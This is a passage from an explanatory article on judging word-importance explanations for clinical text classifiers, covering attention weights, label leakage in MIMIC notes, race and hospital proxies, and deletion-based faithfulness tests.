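The argument for that conclusion comes from *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Jain and Wallace ran the correlation, shuffling and adversarial tests on a wider range of texts. If a model made a prediction because it attended to certain words, then attending to other words should change the prediction, but often it doesn't. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial weights highlighted "was", yet the output was 0.01 both times. Because the adversarial weights are just as consistent with the prediction, Jain and Wallace consider it misleading to present the original weights as the reason for it.

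"Attention is not Explanation" reports an exception in its medical data, where changing the attention usually changed the prediction when the model recognised diabetes from a discharge summary. The paper suggests that a few words are near-certain signs of diabetes and that the prediction depends on attending to them. Many billing codes may be like this, whereas a forecast of death or readmission usually draws on weaker signs spread across the notes.

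Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that "existence does not entail exclusivity". Attention may provide one explanation among several, and finding another doesn't make it false. They add that alternative weights are easy to find because a yes-or-no classifier reduces the whole text to one number. Suppose β · h is 2, 1 and 0 at three positions. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give a total of 1, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0. In a note with 2,000 positions, the weights only have to add up to 1 and produce the right total, so 1,998 of them are free to vary, but these alternatives don't change which weights the classifier used.

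This reply is stronger against the adversarial weights than against the shuffled ones. A deliberate search can find a rare combination of weights that gives the same total. If random shuffling also leaves the output unchanged, the prediction hardly depends on which positions get the most weight, perhaps because the vectors at different positions are nearly alike. In that case, ranking the words by attention does little to explain the prediction.

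Their other objection is that the weights cannot be replaced freely, because the model computes them with a component trained together with the rest of it. Jain and Wallace chose new weights for each text separately and never showed that any single model would produce them.

### Training a model to attend elsewhere

Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained such a model to match the original LSTM's predictions while using different attention weights. On two MIMIC-III tasks, it did this without losing accuracy. Its F-score was 0.775 for recognising diabetes, the same as the original's, and 0.942 for telling chronic from acute anemia, compared with the original's 0.938. Its attention weights differed greatly from the original's, though less than those Jain and Wallace chose separately for each text.

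This supports Jain and Wallace more than the title of the reply suggests, because a complete model can make equally good predictions while attending to different positions. The evidence on the other side comes from a further test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word separately and forced it to use attention weights from elsewhere. If the weights pick out useful words, they should help this network too. The F-scores were:

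| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From the model trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 |

For diabetes, the original weights were much more useful than the alternative ones. For anemia there was no difference, which the researchers attribute partly to the large share of positive cases and partly to alternative weights that stayed closer to the originals. The diabetes comparison used a more extreme version of the alternative model, whose F-score had dropped to 0.690, so it doesn't show that the version with an F-score of 0.775 attended to useless words.

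The simple network's results show that LSTM attention isn't arbitrary, since another model can benefit from it. But a weight can mark a word that is useful for recognising diabetes without showing how much the LSTM's prediction depended on that word. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention correlates poorly with gradients and deletion. They also trained the original model from eight random starting points and found that, for patients without diabetes, attention varied a lot between runs. They use this to argue that the adversarial weights are less remarkable than they seem. This variation also means that retraining the same model could produce a different word list.

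Both papers support narrower claims than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that attention in recurrent models often fails to identify the words a prediction depends on. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights can still contain information about which words are useful, and that finding other weights that give nearly the same prediction is weak evidence against the original ones.

### Later uses of attention

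The four researchers later worked together on *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020). They call it misleading to display attention over the original words when each vector mixes information from several words. They propose using attention, or any other score, only to select a snippet, and then training a separate classifier on the snippet alone. The snippet therefore contains every word the second classifier used, but this method doesn't rank the words within it.

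Feng, Shaib and Rudzicz (2020), in *Explainable Clinical Decision Support from Text*, agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter and present attention as a plausible rationale that may not fully describe the model. Their model predicts sepsis and death by weighting whole sentences. Sentences are easier to read than single words, but a transformer mixes information between them before the model calculates the weights, so a sentence's weight may reflect text in other sentences.

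Transformers have many layers of attention, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) names two standard ways of handling them. Attention rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, to represent information that stays at its own position, and then multiplies the results across successive layers. Its formula doesn't include the predicted class, so it gives the same ranking for every billing code. Relevance propagation divides the score for one class among the inputs, working backwards through all parts of the network. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reports that researchers still widely use raw attention weights for debugging, despite the doubts about them.

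### When a simpler model predicts just as well

In the study of hospital notes, attention raised the LSTM's AUC by 0.08 to 0.13, which only brought it to within 0.01 of bag-of-words logistic regression on all five tasks. For hip complications, logistic regression was clearly better on the area under the precision–recall curve (0.32 against 0.24), which gives more weight to finding rare positive cases. A developer could therefore have used logistic regression, whose word contributions are exact, and had about the same AUC, though its word list would have the problems with correlated words and negation described earlier.

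For assigning billing codes, however, Mullenbach and colleagues report an F-score of 0.539 for the neural model CAML and 0.272 for logistic regression across all 8,922 codes. With only the 50 most common codes, the scores were 0.614 and 0.533. Choosing logistic regression for its readable weights would have roughly halved the F-score on the full task, so a developer has good reason to keep the neural model and explain it with another attribution method.

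## Reading the top words: leaked outcomes, absent words and filler

The lists that Sushil and colleagues published in 2018 are good practice for interpreting ranked words because they include words that reveal the outcome, words that don't appear in the patient's notes and words that seem meaningless. All the lists rank words by unsigned gradients, so a high rank shows that the prediction is sensitive to a word but not the direction of the effect.

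The researchers compared two kinds of classifier. One received the TF-IDF values of the words directly (the "word model" below), and the other received the autoencoder's vector of 800 numbers (the "vector model"). Their AUCs for predicting death were:

| Task | Patients who died | Word model | Vector model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 13.1% | 0.946 | 0.919 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 3.9% | 0.595 | 0.797 |
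| Death within a year of discharge | 12.2% | 0.794 | 0.798 |

The differences on the first two tasks were statistically significant. For death in hospital, the researchers also published the top ten words for two patients who died. The word model predicted both deaths, but the vector model missed the first.

| Rank | Patient 1, word model | Patient 2, word model | Patient 1, vector model | Patient 2, vector model |
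|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | expired | expired | cad | vasopressin |
| 2 | autopsy | autopsy | cabg | pressors |
| 3 | cmo | morgue | pre-op | focused |
| 4 | pre-bypass | cmo | preop | dnr |
| 5 | morgue | toradol | numeric_val | dopamine |
| 6 | diseasecoronary | diseasecoronary | no | acidosis |
| 7 | deline | deline | bypass | levophed |
| 8 | prebypass | prebypass | sternotomy | pressor |
| 9 | death | pre-bypass | lat | cvvhd |
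| 10 | decannulation | asystolic | ptx | cvvh |

"Cmo" stands for "comfort measures only", meaning that staff have stopped trying to prolong the patient's life. "Dnr" stands for "do not resuscitate". "Cad" is coronary artery disease, and "cabg" is bypass surgery for it. Pressors are drugs that raise blood pressure, such as vasopressin, dopamine and Levophed. "Cvvh" and "cvvhd" are forms of continuous dialysis, and "numeric_val" is a placeholder that replaced numbers in the text.

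### Words that give away the outcome

The word model's top five words for both patients include "expired", "autopsy" and "morgue". These are examples of label leakage, because staff write them after the patient has died. The researchers excluded discharge reports to prevent this, but they kept all other notes up to the end of the stay, which also record deaths. A chi-square test on the same data also ranked "autopsy", "expired" and "funeral" highly, which confirms that such words are associated with death in the notes themselves.

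The AUC of 0.946 therefore partly measures how well the model detects deaths that have already happened. This is obvious from the word list but can't be seen from the score alone.

The same notes can be used to predict death after discharge, since the patient was alive when the last one was written. The word model did much worse on those tasks, but the loss of words like "expired" is only one possible reason. Deaths weeks or months ahead are harder to predict, and the 30-day model had few deaths to learn from. It also had ten layers, compared with one for the one-year model, so poor training may explain part of its very low AUC.

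*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) had already described this problem, using the prediction of death from all data up to the time of death as its example of leakage that can make a result meaningless. A related form is still common. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted death in hospital using only the billing codes for the same stay, which coders finalise after discharge. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.976 on MIMIC-IV, and the codes with the highest odds ratios included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. They then reviewed 100 prediction studies that used the MIMIC collections. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current stay, 37 (40.2%) used that stay's codes as inputs, although the documentation of both collections warns against it.

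"Cmo" differs because staff write it while the patient is alive. But they already expect the patient to die, so a warning is of little use to them. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) describes this as detecting an outcome instead of predicting it, and gives the example of a family's decision to withdraw a ventilator. One solution it suggests is to count contact with palliative care as part of the outcome. The model then has to predict the move to comfort care too, using notes written before that decision.

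"Dnr" is harder to classify, since a stable patient may ask on the day of admission not to be resuscitated. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) distinguishes information that becomes available only after the prediction from signs of the staff's judgement that are available beforehand, such as an unplanned test or a consultation. Using these signs isn't leakage and can improve a forecast, but if a model relies on them, its predictions may mostly repeat what doctors already think.

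### Cutting the notes at the time of prediction

Developers can avoid leakage by choosing the time of prediction first and then using only the notes available at that time. For example, Mahbub, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Unstructured clinical notes within the 24 hours since admission*, predicted death among intensive care patients in MIMIC-III from the notes of the first 24 hours. Developers using such a cut-off also need to exclude patients who died within those 24 hours, or some of the notes will still contain "expired".

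The time written on a note can be misleading, because a nurse may describe the morning in a note saved that evening. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time the record system stored each item. They also suggest that papers state when each type of input becomes available.

A simple test can show whether the cut-off works. *OncoTraj* (2026), a benchmark for predicting when lung cancers become resistant to a drug, builds its inputs twice, once with the cut-off applied and once after deleting all later records. The two versions must be identical. The developers added this test after finding that two inputs included tumour samples from after the cut-off. Removing those samples lowered the AUC from 0.92 to chance. The original label was also a problem, because nearly every patient's cancer eventually progressed, which left almost nothing to predict. The benchmark doesn't use notes, but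 the same test would work for them.

Some words that nearly state the outcome can remain even after careful filtering by date. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, trained a transformer to predict which patients would go home the day after elective spine surgery. Of 1,956 hospital stays, 438 ended the next day. The researchers filtered the notes by date, but "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc" still had some of the highest SHAP scores. They masked high-scoring words that were also on a prepared list of discharge terms, then retrained the model. The AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.85, and the model found 57% of next-day discharges, down from 68%. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, improved from 0.093 to 0.071.

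The study had no control model trained with random words masked, so the improvement may not be due to the specific words it masked. The masking was also incomplete. In the paper's example, it hid "tomorrow" but left "likely home".

How the researchers filtered the notes may also have given away the outcome. For patients who went home the next day, they kept only notes from the day of surgery. For the others, they dropped notes from the day before discharge on, so a patient who stayed a week could have notes from several days after surgery. A model might learn to recognise those later notes. A cut-off should follow the same rule for every patient and not depend on the outcome.

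Whether to mask "discharge tomorrow" depends on what the model is for. A surgeon who writes this on the day of surgery is recording a plan. A manager allocating beds would want the model to use the phrase, but it is no help in a model meant to give the surgeon new information.

*Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by the same team, shows how masking can appear to work better than it does. The researchers combined the notes with other patient data in four models. After masking, the Brier scores of the three tree-based models improved from about 0.10 to between 0.02 and 0.03, but these models no longer predicted any next-day discharges. The published precision implies that only about 4% of patients in the test with masking went home the next day, compared with about 22% in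 the test without it. When an outcome is this rare, a model can get a low Brier score by always predicting a low probability, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

### Is the list about this patient?

The word model's lists for the two patients share eight of their ten words, in nearly the same order, so they look more like a global list than the per-patient lists they are supposed to be. The vector model's lists for the two patients have no words in common.

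This is expected of a linear model. In logistic regression, a word's gradient is its weight multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. That factor is the same for every word in a patient's notes, so sorting by gradient gives every patient the same list, even patients whose notes contain none of the words on it. *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient* (2016) deliberately uses gradients as a global summary, averaging them across inputs to get a single ranking of words for a bag-of-words model.

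The word model in the hospital study had seven layers of 980 sigmoid units, so it wasn't linear. But a sigmoid unit responds almost in proportion to its input over part of its range, and if most units stay within that part, the network behaves almost linearly. The vector model used units that output zero for any negative input, and a unit that outputs zero adds nothing to the gradient. Different patients switch on different units, so their lists can differ completely. The contrast between the two models may therefore come partly from the type of unit, not only from the input.

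Another, simpler explanation for the shared words is that both patients died, so their notes may both contain "expired" and "autopsy". Making the list for a patient who survived and never had surgery would test this. If "morgue" and "pre-bypass" are still near the top, the list describes the model in general. Multiplying each gradient by the word's value would then give a list that depends on the patient's notes.

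### Words that are not in the notes

Most of the top words in the vector model's lists for death after discharge don't occur in the patient's notes. Sushil and colleagues published these lists for one patient, who died within 30 days. The 30-day list begins with "leaflet", "structurally" and "pacemaker", and the one-year list with "magnevist", "signal" and "decisions". Magnevist is an MRI contrast agent that contains gadolinium, and both "gadolinium" and "mri" appear further down the one-year list.

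The researchers conclude that the model uses the absence of words as a clue. The model may indeed have learned that patients without an MRI report have a different risk, but an absent word can have a large gradient even if its absence had almost no effect on the prediction.

One way to tell these readings apart is to compare the patient with the average, as described earlier for linear models. The researchers' list for predicting a male patient's sex includes both "she" and "uterus". Suppose the model has these gradients for the class "male" (the numbers are invented):

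| Absent word | Gradient | Average value | Gradient × (0 − average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | −0.02 | 3.0 | +0.060 |
| uterus | −0.05 | 0.1 | +0.005 |

"Uterus" has the larger gradient, but its absence is weak evidence because most women's notes don't mention it either. The absence of "she" is much stronger evidence. "Magnevist" is probably more like "uterus", since most patients never have the scan.

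The other check is to add the word to the notes and rerun the model. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) points out that a gradient describes tiny changes to the input, which don't correspond to any real text. A note can only mention a word a whole number of times. If 50 of the 24,650 training patients had "magnevist" in their notes, a single mention would raise its TF-IDF value from 0 to 6.2, and the gradient at 0 may not predict the effect of so large a change. Adding only that word also makes the record unrealistic, since real notes that mention Magnevist contain a whole MRI report. Adding the typical words of such a report together would be more realistic.

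A third possibility is that an absent word shares the score of a related word that is present. "Norepinephrine" could share the score of "levophed", for example, and "gadolinium" could rank high because the notes contain other words from scan reports. To check whether this is likely, one can list the words whose encoder weights are most similar to the absent word's and search the notes for them.

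For another patient, who had a digestive disease, the top-ranked word for both the diagnosis and the procedure category was "numeric_val", the placeholder for numbers. According to the researchers, the patient's notes contained no numbers, and the model may have used this as a sign that certain laboratory tests were not done. But some records in this study were as short as 13 tokens, so the numbers could be missing simply because the patient had very few notes. Comparing this patient with others whose records are equally short would help separate the two explanations.

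It's also worth searching the original text for numbers. The basic TF-IDF formula gives a word that occurs in every patient's notes a value of log(1), or zero. Software that treats zero as absence would then report the word as missing from notes that contain it many times.

### Template text, joined words and filler

The diagnosis list for the same patient has twelve words:

numeric_val, previous, rhythm, no, flexure, dementia, brbpr, of, sinus, for, to, tracing

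Only two of them clearly suggest a digestive disease. "Flexure" can mean a bend in the colon, and "brbpr" stands for "bright red blood per rectum". Six others occur in one standard sentence from reports of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The sentence begins "Sinus rhythm. Compared to the previous tracing of" and appears often in this patient's notes.

Sushil and colleagues point out that many of these words make no sense outside their sentences, and that the list groups words that occur together even though the model never received their order. These observations don't explain why words from a heart test, such as "rhythm" and "tracing", would suggest a digestive disease, and they may not suggest one. The method takes the maximum over all categories, so these words may be on the list only because they matter for heart disease. Gradients for the digestive category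 alone would settle this.

Words like "of", "for" and "to" may appear among the top words because of the scale of TF-IDF values, as with "pt" and "levophed" earlier, but the effect is more extreme. If "of" occurs in the notes of 24,600 of the 24,650 training patients and "brbpr" in those of 250, then at equal gradients one more mention of "brbpr" changes the prediction over 2,000 times as much. Before interpreting a common word, one should multiply its gradient by the change that one mention makes to its TF-IDF value.

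"Diseasecoronary", which is on both of the word model's lists for death in hospital, is probably a text-cleaning error. If a template prints "coronary artery disease/coronary artery bypass" and the software deletes the slash without adding a space, "disease" and "coronary" become one word. That word is rare in ordinary writing, so it is a good marker of the template. "Pre-bypass" and "prebypass" also suggest heart surgery, and so perhaps does "deline", which may refer to taking out a patient's lines and tubes. The lists don't show whether a word counts towards death or survival, and these words could well count towards survival, as many patients recover from planned heart surgery. The quickest way to find out what an odd token means is usually to read twenty passages that contain it and record what type of note each comes from.

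A word can also look like filler when it isn't. "Focused" ranks third for the second patient in the vector model, next to the names of drugs for dangerously low blood pressure. It may come from reports of a focused heart ultrasound, a quick scan that doctors use in emergencies.

Filler appears in lists from other methods too. In *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification*, Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to sort reports of safety incidents in a hospital's maternity units into seven types. The best one, an SVM that used text representations from a transformer, classified 95 of 126 test reports correctly. The researchers explained its predictions with LIME, which highlighted "our", "handle" and "or" in one report that the classifier had correctly assigned to "equipment or devices". They consider these words irrelevant and conclude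 that the classifier sometimes relies on arbitrary words.

That may be too harsh here. A handle can be part of a device, and "OR", the usual abbreviation for "operating room", appears in capitals among the study's top words for problems with supplies. But the top five words for missed or incorrect assessments include "was" and "till", which have no obvious medical meaning.

Two graduate students then judged, for each test report, whether at least one highlighted word was relevant to the predicted type:

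| Highlighted words | Reports | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| At least one relevant | 93 | 78 (84%) |
| None relevant | 33 | 17 (52%) |

A list with no relevant word is therefore a useful warning sign. Checking only the 33 reports with such lists would have caught 16 of the 31 errors, though about half of those 33 predictions were correct. A prediction can also be wrong when its list includes a relevant word. For example, the classifier labelled one equipment problem as a medication incident, and LIME highlighted "pitocin", a drug given during labour, along with "pump".

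### Does the vector model use the patient's overall condition?

Sushil and colleagues conclude from the four lists for death in hospital that the word model picks up direct signs of death, while the vector model uses features of the patient's overall condition. The second patient's list fits this description. Eight of its ten words concern low blood pressure, dialysis or acidosis (too much acid in the blood), which together describe someone whose organs are failing.

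The first patient's list doesn't fit as well. Six of the ten words, including "cabg", "pre-op" and "sternotomy" (cutting through the breastbone), are about a single operation. They describe why the patient was in hospital but not how the patient was doing, and the model failed to predict this death.

Two patients are too few to support a general claim, particularly as the researchers chose them to illustrate a success and a failure. Another explanation for the lists, less favourable to the model, is that compressing 71,001 words into 800 numbers may have lost some of the information in rare words such as "morgue", so the model had to use what was left. This would also explain its lower AUC for death in hospital.

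The results for death after discharge offer some further evidence, because no model could use outcome words there. The vector model did much better at 30 days, but there was no significant difference at a year. If attention to the overall condition were a general advantage, the vector model should have done better at both. The number of deaths available for training may therefore matter more than the kind of words the model uses.

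About 400 of the 3,081 test patients died in hospital. A proper test of the claim would be to make both lists for all of them and count how many top words refer to death, treatment or surgery. Deleting the outcome words and measuring how much each model's AUC falls would show how much the model depends on them.

### Words that stand for race or hospital

A word with an obvious medical meaning may still serve mainly as a sign of who the patient is. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether nurses' notes reveal a patient's race after all direct mentions of it have been removed. The notes covered 28,032 patients from MIMIC-III and 29,807 from Columbia University Medical Center, all of whom described themselves as Black or White. A combination of logistic regression and decision trees told the two groups apart with an AUC of 0.83 in MIMIC-III and 0.78 at Columbia.

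In MIMIC-III, the words that pointed to White patients included "reddened", "ecchymotic" (bruised), "pale" and "husband". Words that pointed to Black patients included "sickle", "asthma", "obese" and "members", as in "family members". Some of these words reflect real differences in how common a disease is. The researchers see no medical reason for bruising to be rarer in Black patients, though, and suggest that staff may be missing it on darker skin. Even among married women, notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients.

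The problem remained even after the researchers removed the 25 most predictive words for each race, with an AUC of 0.73 in MIMIC-III.

They also asked 42 physicians to guess the patient's race from ten notes, and the physicians were right 54% of the time. The researchers conclude that human experts couldn't spot a model that was using race. But the comparison is unfair to the physicians. A model had classified four of the ten notes correctly, got four wrong and been unsure about two, so it would also have been right only about half the time. The models with the AUCs above had all of a patient's notes. Still, a doctor who sees "reddened" on a list for skin infection has no reason to suspect that the word also carries information about race.

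In a simulation, researchers invented a treatment that eligible White patients received more often than eligible Black patients, and trained a model to recommend it from notes without direct mentions of race. A gap of 30 percentage points in the training data led to a gap of nearly 10 points in the model's recommendations.

Words can reveal a note's hospital in the same way. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) used a collection of social history notes labelled for drug abuse. The label applied to 41.1% of the notes from the University of Washington but only 19.8% of those from MIMIC-III, probably because of how the notes were selected. Any phrase typical of the Washington notes, even a template heading, therefore predicts drug abuse in this collection.

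The researchers trained logistic regression on notes from both hospitals, then varied each hospital's share of positive cases in the test data. The area under the precision–recall curve ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. They then added the hospital as an input during training. To make a prediction, they calculated the probability of drug abuse as if the note came from each hospital in turn, and averaged the results, weighted by each hospital's share of the training data. This narrowed the range to 0.90 to 0.94. The adjusted model did better than the original when more of the positive cases came from MIMIC-III, but slightly worse when more came from Washington.

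One could use the same adjustment to check a word list. If a word's weight shrinks a lot once the model also receives the hospital as an input, the word was probably a proxy for the hospital. For race, one can train a second model to predict it from the same notes and look for words that rank high on both models' lists. One also has to compare the original model's errors between groups, because a proxy made up of hundreds of weak words won't show up in a top ten.

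### What to check next

| What is on the list | Possible causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| A word that states the outcome ("expired") | Notes written after the event | Cut the notes at the time of prediction and retrain |
| A decision by staff ("cmo", "discharge tomorrow") | Staff already expect the outcome | Decide whether the user needs a prediction at that point |
| The same words for every patient | A nearly linear model ranked by gradient | Multiply by the word's value and compare very different patients |
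| A word that isn't in the notes | Informative absence, a hypothetical effect, a related word or a processing error | Search the original text, compare with the average and add the word |
| Template or function words | Differences in scale, another class or a type of note | Use one class, rescale the gradients and read the word in context |
| Joined words ("diseasecoronary") | Text-cleaning errors | Correct the cleaning step and retrain |
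| A word with a weak medical link to the outcome ("husband") | Race, sex or hospital | Predict that trait from the notes and compare errors between groups |

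## Testing whether the top words drive the prediction

Checking whether a word list describes the classifier accurately requires experiments on the classifier, because a list can be right or wrong regardless of whether its words make medical sense. The easiest experiment is to delete the top words and measure how much the prediction changes.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Suppose a classifier puts a patient's risk of dying in hospital at 0.82. Without the five top-ranked words the risk is 0.41, and with only those five words it is 0.74. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defined two scores for this experiment:

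comprehensiveness = p(whole note) − p(note without the top words) = 0.82 − 0.41 = 0.41

sufficiency = p(whole note) − p(top words alone) = 0.82 − 0.74 = 0.08

Here p is the probability of the class that the model predicted from the whole note. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the deleted words. Despite the name, low sufficiency is good, because it means the top words alone nearly reproduce the prediction. Negative comprehensiveness means deleting the top words made the model more confident in its original prediction.

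Neither score means much until it is compared with the score for random words. A fall in risk of 0.41 after deleting the top five words is impressive if deleting five random words lowers the risk by 0.02 on average, but if the random deletions lower it by 0.35, the model is just sensitive to missing text. DeYoung and colleagues averaged ten random rankings for this comparison. Most words in a note are ones like "of" and "the", which usually have little effect on the prediction, so randomly chosen medical terms make a stricter comparison. With ten random sets, the test takes about 23 runs of the model per note, far fewer than LIME needs to make one list.

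The random comparison can show that the words in a convincing list don't drive the prediction. One of the ERASER tasks was to read an article about a clinical trial and decide whether the treatment had raised, lowered or not changed an outcome. Attention was far better than gradients or LIME at matching the passages that human annotators had marked. But its comprehensiveness was −0.002, compared with −0.001 for random words, so deleting its top words didn't lower the model's confidence. The classifier was weak, with an F-score of 0.429, so no ranking could have found much that drove its predictions.

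Like leave-one-out scores, a deletion test can miss repeated information, so it should delete every copy of a word. Synonyms are harder to deal with, and they can make the two scores disagree. Imagine a model that adds 0.6 to the risk if a note contains "expired" or "deceased" (or both) and 0.2 if it contains "intubated". A note with all three words has a risk of 0.8. Compare two lists of one word each:

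| List | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| expired | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| intubated | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

"Intubated" has the better comprehensiveness and "expired" the better sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals are possible between any two of three common tests. The third is infidelity, the average of

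(change predicted by the attribution scores − actual change in the output)²

over many alterations of the text. Infidelity depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Doubling every score on a list leaves comprehensiveness and sufficiency unchanged but can make infidelity much worse.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers should justify their choice of test by what the explanation is for. A developer who wants to find every leaked word should care most about comprehensiveness. Sufficiency matters more if a doctor will read only the highlighted words.

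### Perturbation curves

Five words is an arbitrary number. A perturbation curve avoids choosing one by deleting the words one after another, highest-ranked first, and recording the prediction each time. For a note with N words, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall:

AOPC = (1/N) × sum over i from 1 to N of [p(note) − p(note without its top i words)]

DeYoung and colleagues shortened this to five steps, deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

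*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses two linear models to show that AOPC depends on the model as well as the list. Each model has four inputs, all equal to 1. The first model's weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second's are 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both models output 1.0, and the weights explain both perfectly. Deleting the first model's inputs one at a time, largest weight first, lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, for an average of 0.75. For the second model, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for an average of 0.90. The second model scores higher only because it relies mostly on one input.

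Redundancy can also lower the highest possible score. If a model adds 0.7 when either of two inputs is present and 0.3 when either of two others is present, no ranking can score above 0.6. If it adds each amount only when both inputs in the pair are present, the limit is 0.925. Hospital notes contain a lot of repetition, so a modest score may be close to the best possible.

The same problem appears in real models. On short restaurant and shop reviews, Edin and colleagues found an upper limit of around 0.3 for one transformer and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Their remedy is to rescale each score:

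normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

Finding the exact limits means trying every order of deletion, so in practice the search keeps only the most promising orders. It still took about 10 minutes for a text of 512 tokens, and the number of model runs grows with the square of the length. A discharge summary of 2,000 tokens would need roughly 15 times as many runs, and each would be slower.

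A developer choosing between LIME and integrated gradients for one classifier can usually skip rescaling, because it mostly preserved the ranking of the attribution methods within each model. On some datasets it changed the ranking of the models considerably, so it matters when someone wants to show that one classifier is easier to explain than another.

### A deletion test on kidney-stone patients

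*Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* applied a deletion test to 467 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries of adults with kidney stones. The researchers trained ModernBERT, a transformer, to predict whether a patient's stay was longer than the group's median. They cut each summary to 1,024 tokens and explained the predictions with LIME, which estimates each word's score from masked copies of the text.

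For 20 test patients, the researchers deleted LIME's top ten tokens one at a time. The model's confidence typically fell sharply after the first one or two deletions and barely changed after three or four. Deleting random tokens lowered it less and more gradually. The tokens at the top of the list therefore did matter to the prediction, but the researchers warn that showing all ten invites readers to interpret words with almost no influence.

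That advice is sensible, but the flat part of the curve is weaker evidence than it looks. The test deletes the eighth token only after the seven above it, when the prediction may already have changed as much as it can. Deleting only the eighth token from the intact note would be a fairer test of its influence.

The researchers then pooled the 20 lists, giving 200 tokens. The most frequent included underscores, numbers and words such as "no", "and" and "Your". After removing these filler tokens, they were left with terms such as "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" (an examination of the bladder with a camera) and "ureteral". They treat the fillers as a weakness of explanations made from single tokens.

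The underscores may instead rank high because the model relies on them. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) found features inside another clinical transformer, ClinicalBERT, that respond to line breaks, section markers and the placeholders for removed names. It suggests that such patterns may correlate with patient outcomes because they reflect how much staff wrote or how they laid out the note. If ModernBERT had learned something similar, a list with underscores near the top would be accurate, and filtering them out would hide a fault in the classifier. Deleting only the underscores and rerunning the model would help show whether it relies on them.

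In the last experiment, the researchers wrote a short note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, chest pain and signs of heart damage. They used LIME to make 500 versions with random words masked. For 86 of them (17.2%), the model still put the probability of a long stay above 0.75. One of these began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes" and scored 0.778.

The researchers conclude that LIME learns from texts far from anything in the model's training data. The concern is fair, but one invented note can't show how often it matters. The paper also doesn't give the prediction for the intact note, so it's unclear whether 0.778 is high for this patient. The model was trained only on patients with kidney stones, so a note about chest pain differed from its training data even before the masking.

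The paper's warning about unstable LIME lists is an argument from how LIME works, and the researchers don't report any repeated runs.

### Putting words back

Insertion is the reverse of deletion. It starts from a masked text, restores the top words and measures how far the prediction recovers. In *Behind the [MASK]*, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026) used both tests on classifiers that detect dementia. The texts were transcripts of 48 people describing a picture, not patient notes. Half of the speakers had Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia.

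They compared three versions of BERT, an older transformer. One placed the transcript inside a prompt and predicted the diagnosis by filling in a blank. The second was a standard classifier, and the third was the same but also received the prompt. They trained each version from five random seeds and ranked the tokens by integrated gradients. The table shows the average change in the predicted probability of dementia after masking or restoring the top 5% or 20% of tokens. A faithful list should give positive numbers.

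| Model | Deletion, 5% | Deletion, 20% | Insertion, 5% | Insertion, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank | 0.008 | 0.006 | −0.019 | −0.035 |
| Standard | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| Standard with prompt | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.028 | 0.079 |

The fill-in-the-blank model had the highest accuracy, 0.83 compared with 0.81 for the others, a difference of about one transcript in 48. But restoring its top words made it less confident of dementia, so its accuracy gave no assurance about its word lists.

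All the deletion effects are small too, and the study has no random ranking to compare them with. The published definition of insertion starts with only the selected tokens masked and then restores them, which would give the same result as deletion. The published results for insertion and deletion differ, so the starting text probably had more words masked. Anyone repeating the test should state what the starting text contains.

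### The dispute over broken text

LIME computes its word scores from the classifier's output on masked text, and a deletion test checks those scores on more masked text. If the classifier responds strangely to the gaps, the list and the test may be wrong in the same way.

The usual objection is that nobody can tell whether a fall in confidence comes from the lost information or from the unnatural text. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject this argument in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They reply that, for a given trained model, the change in the words clearly caused the change in the prediction.

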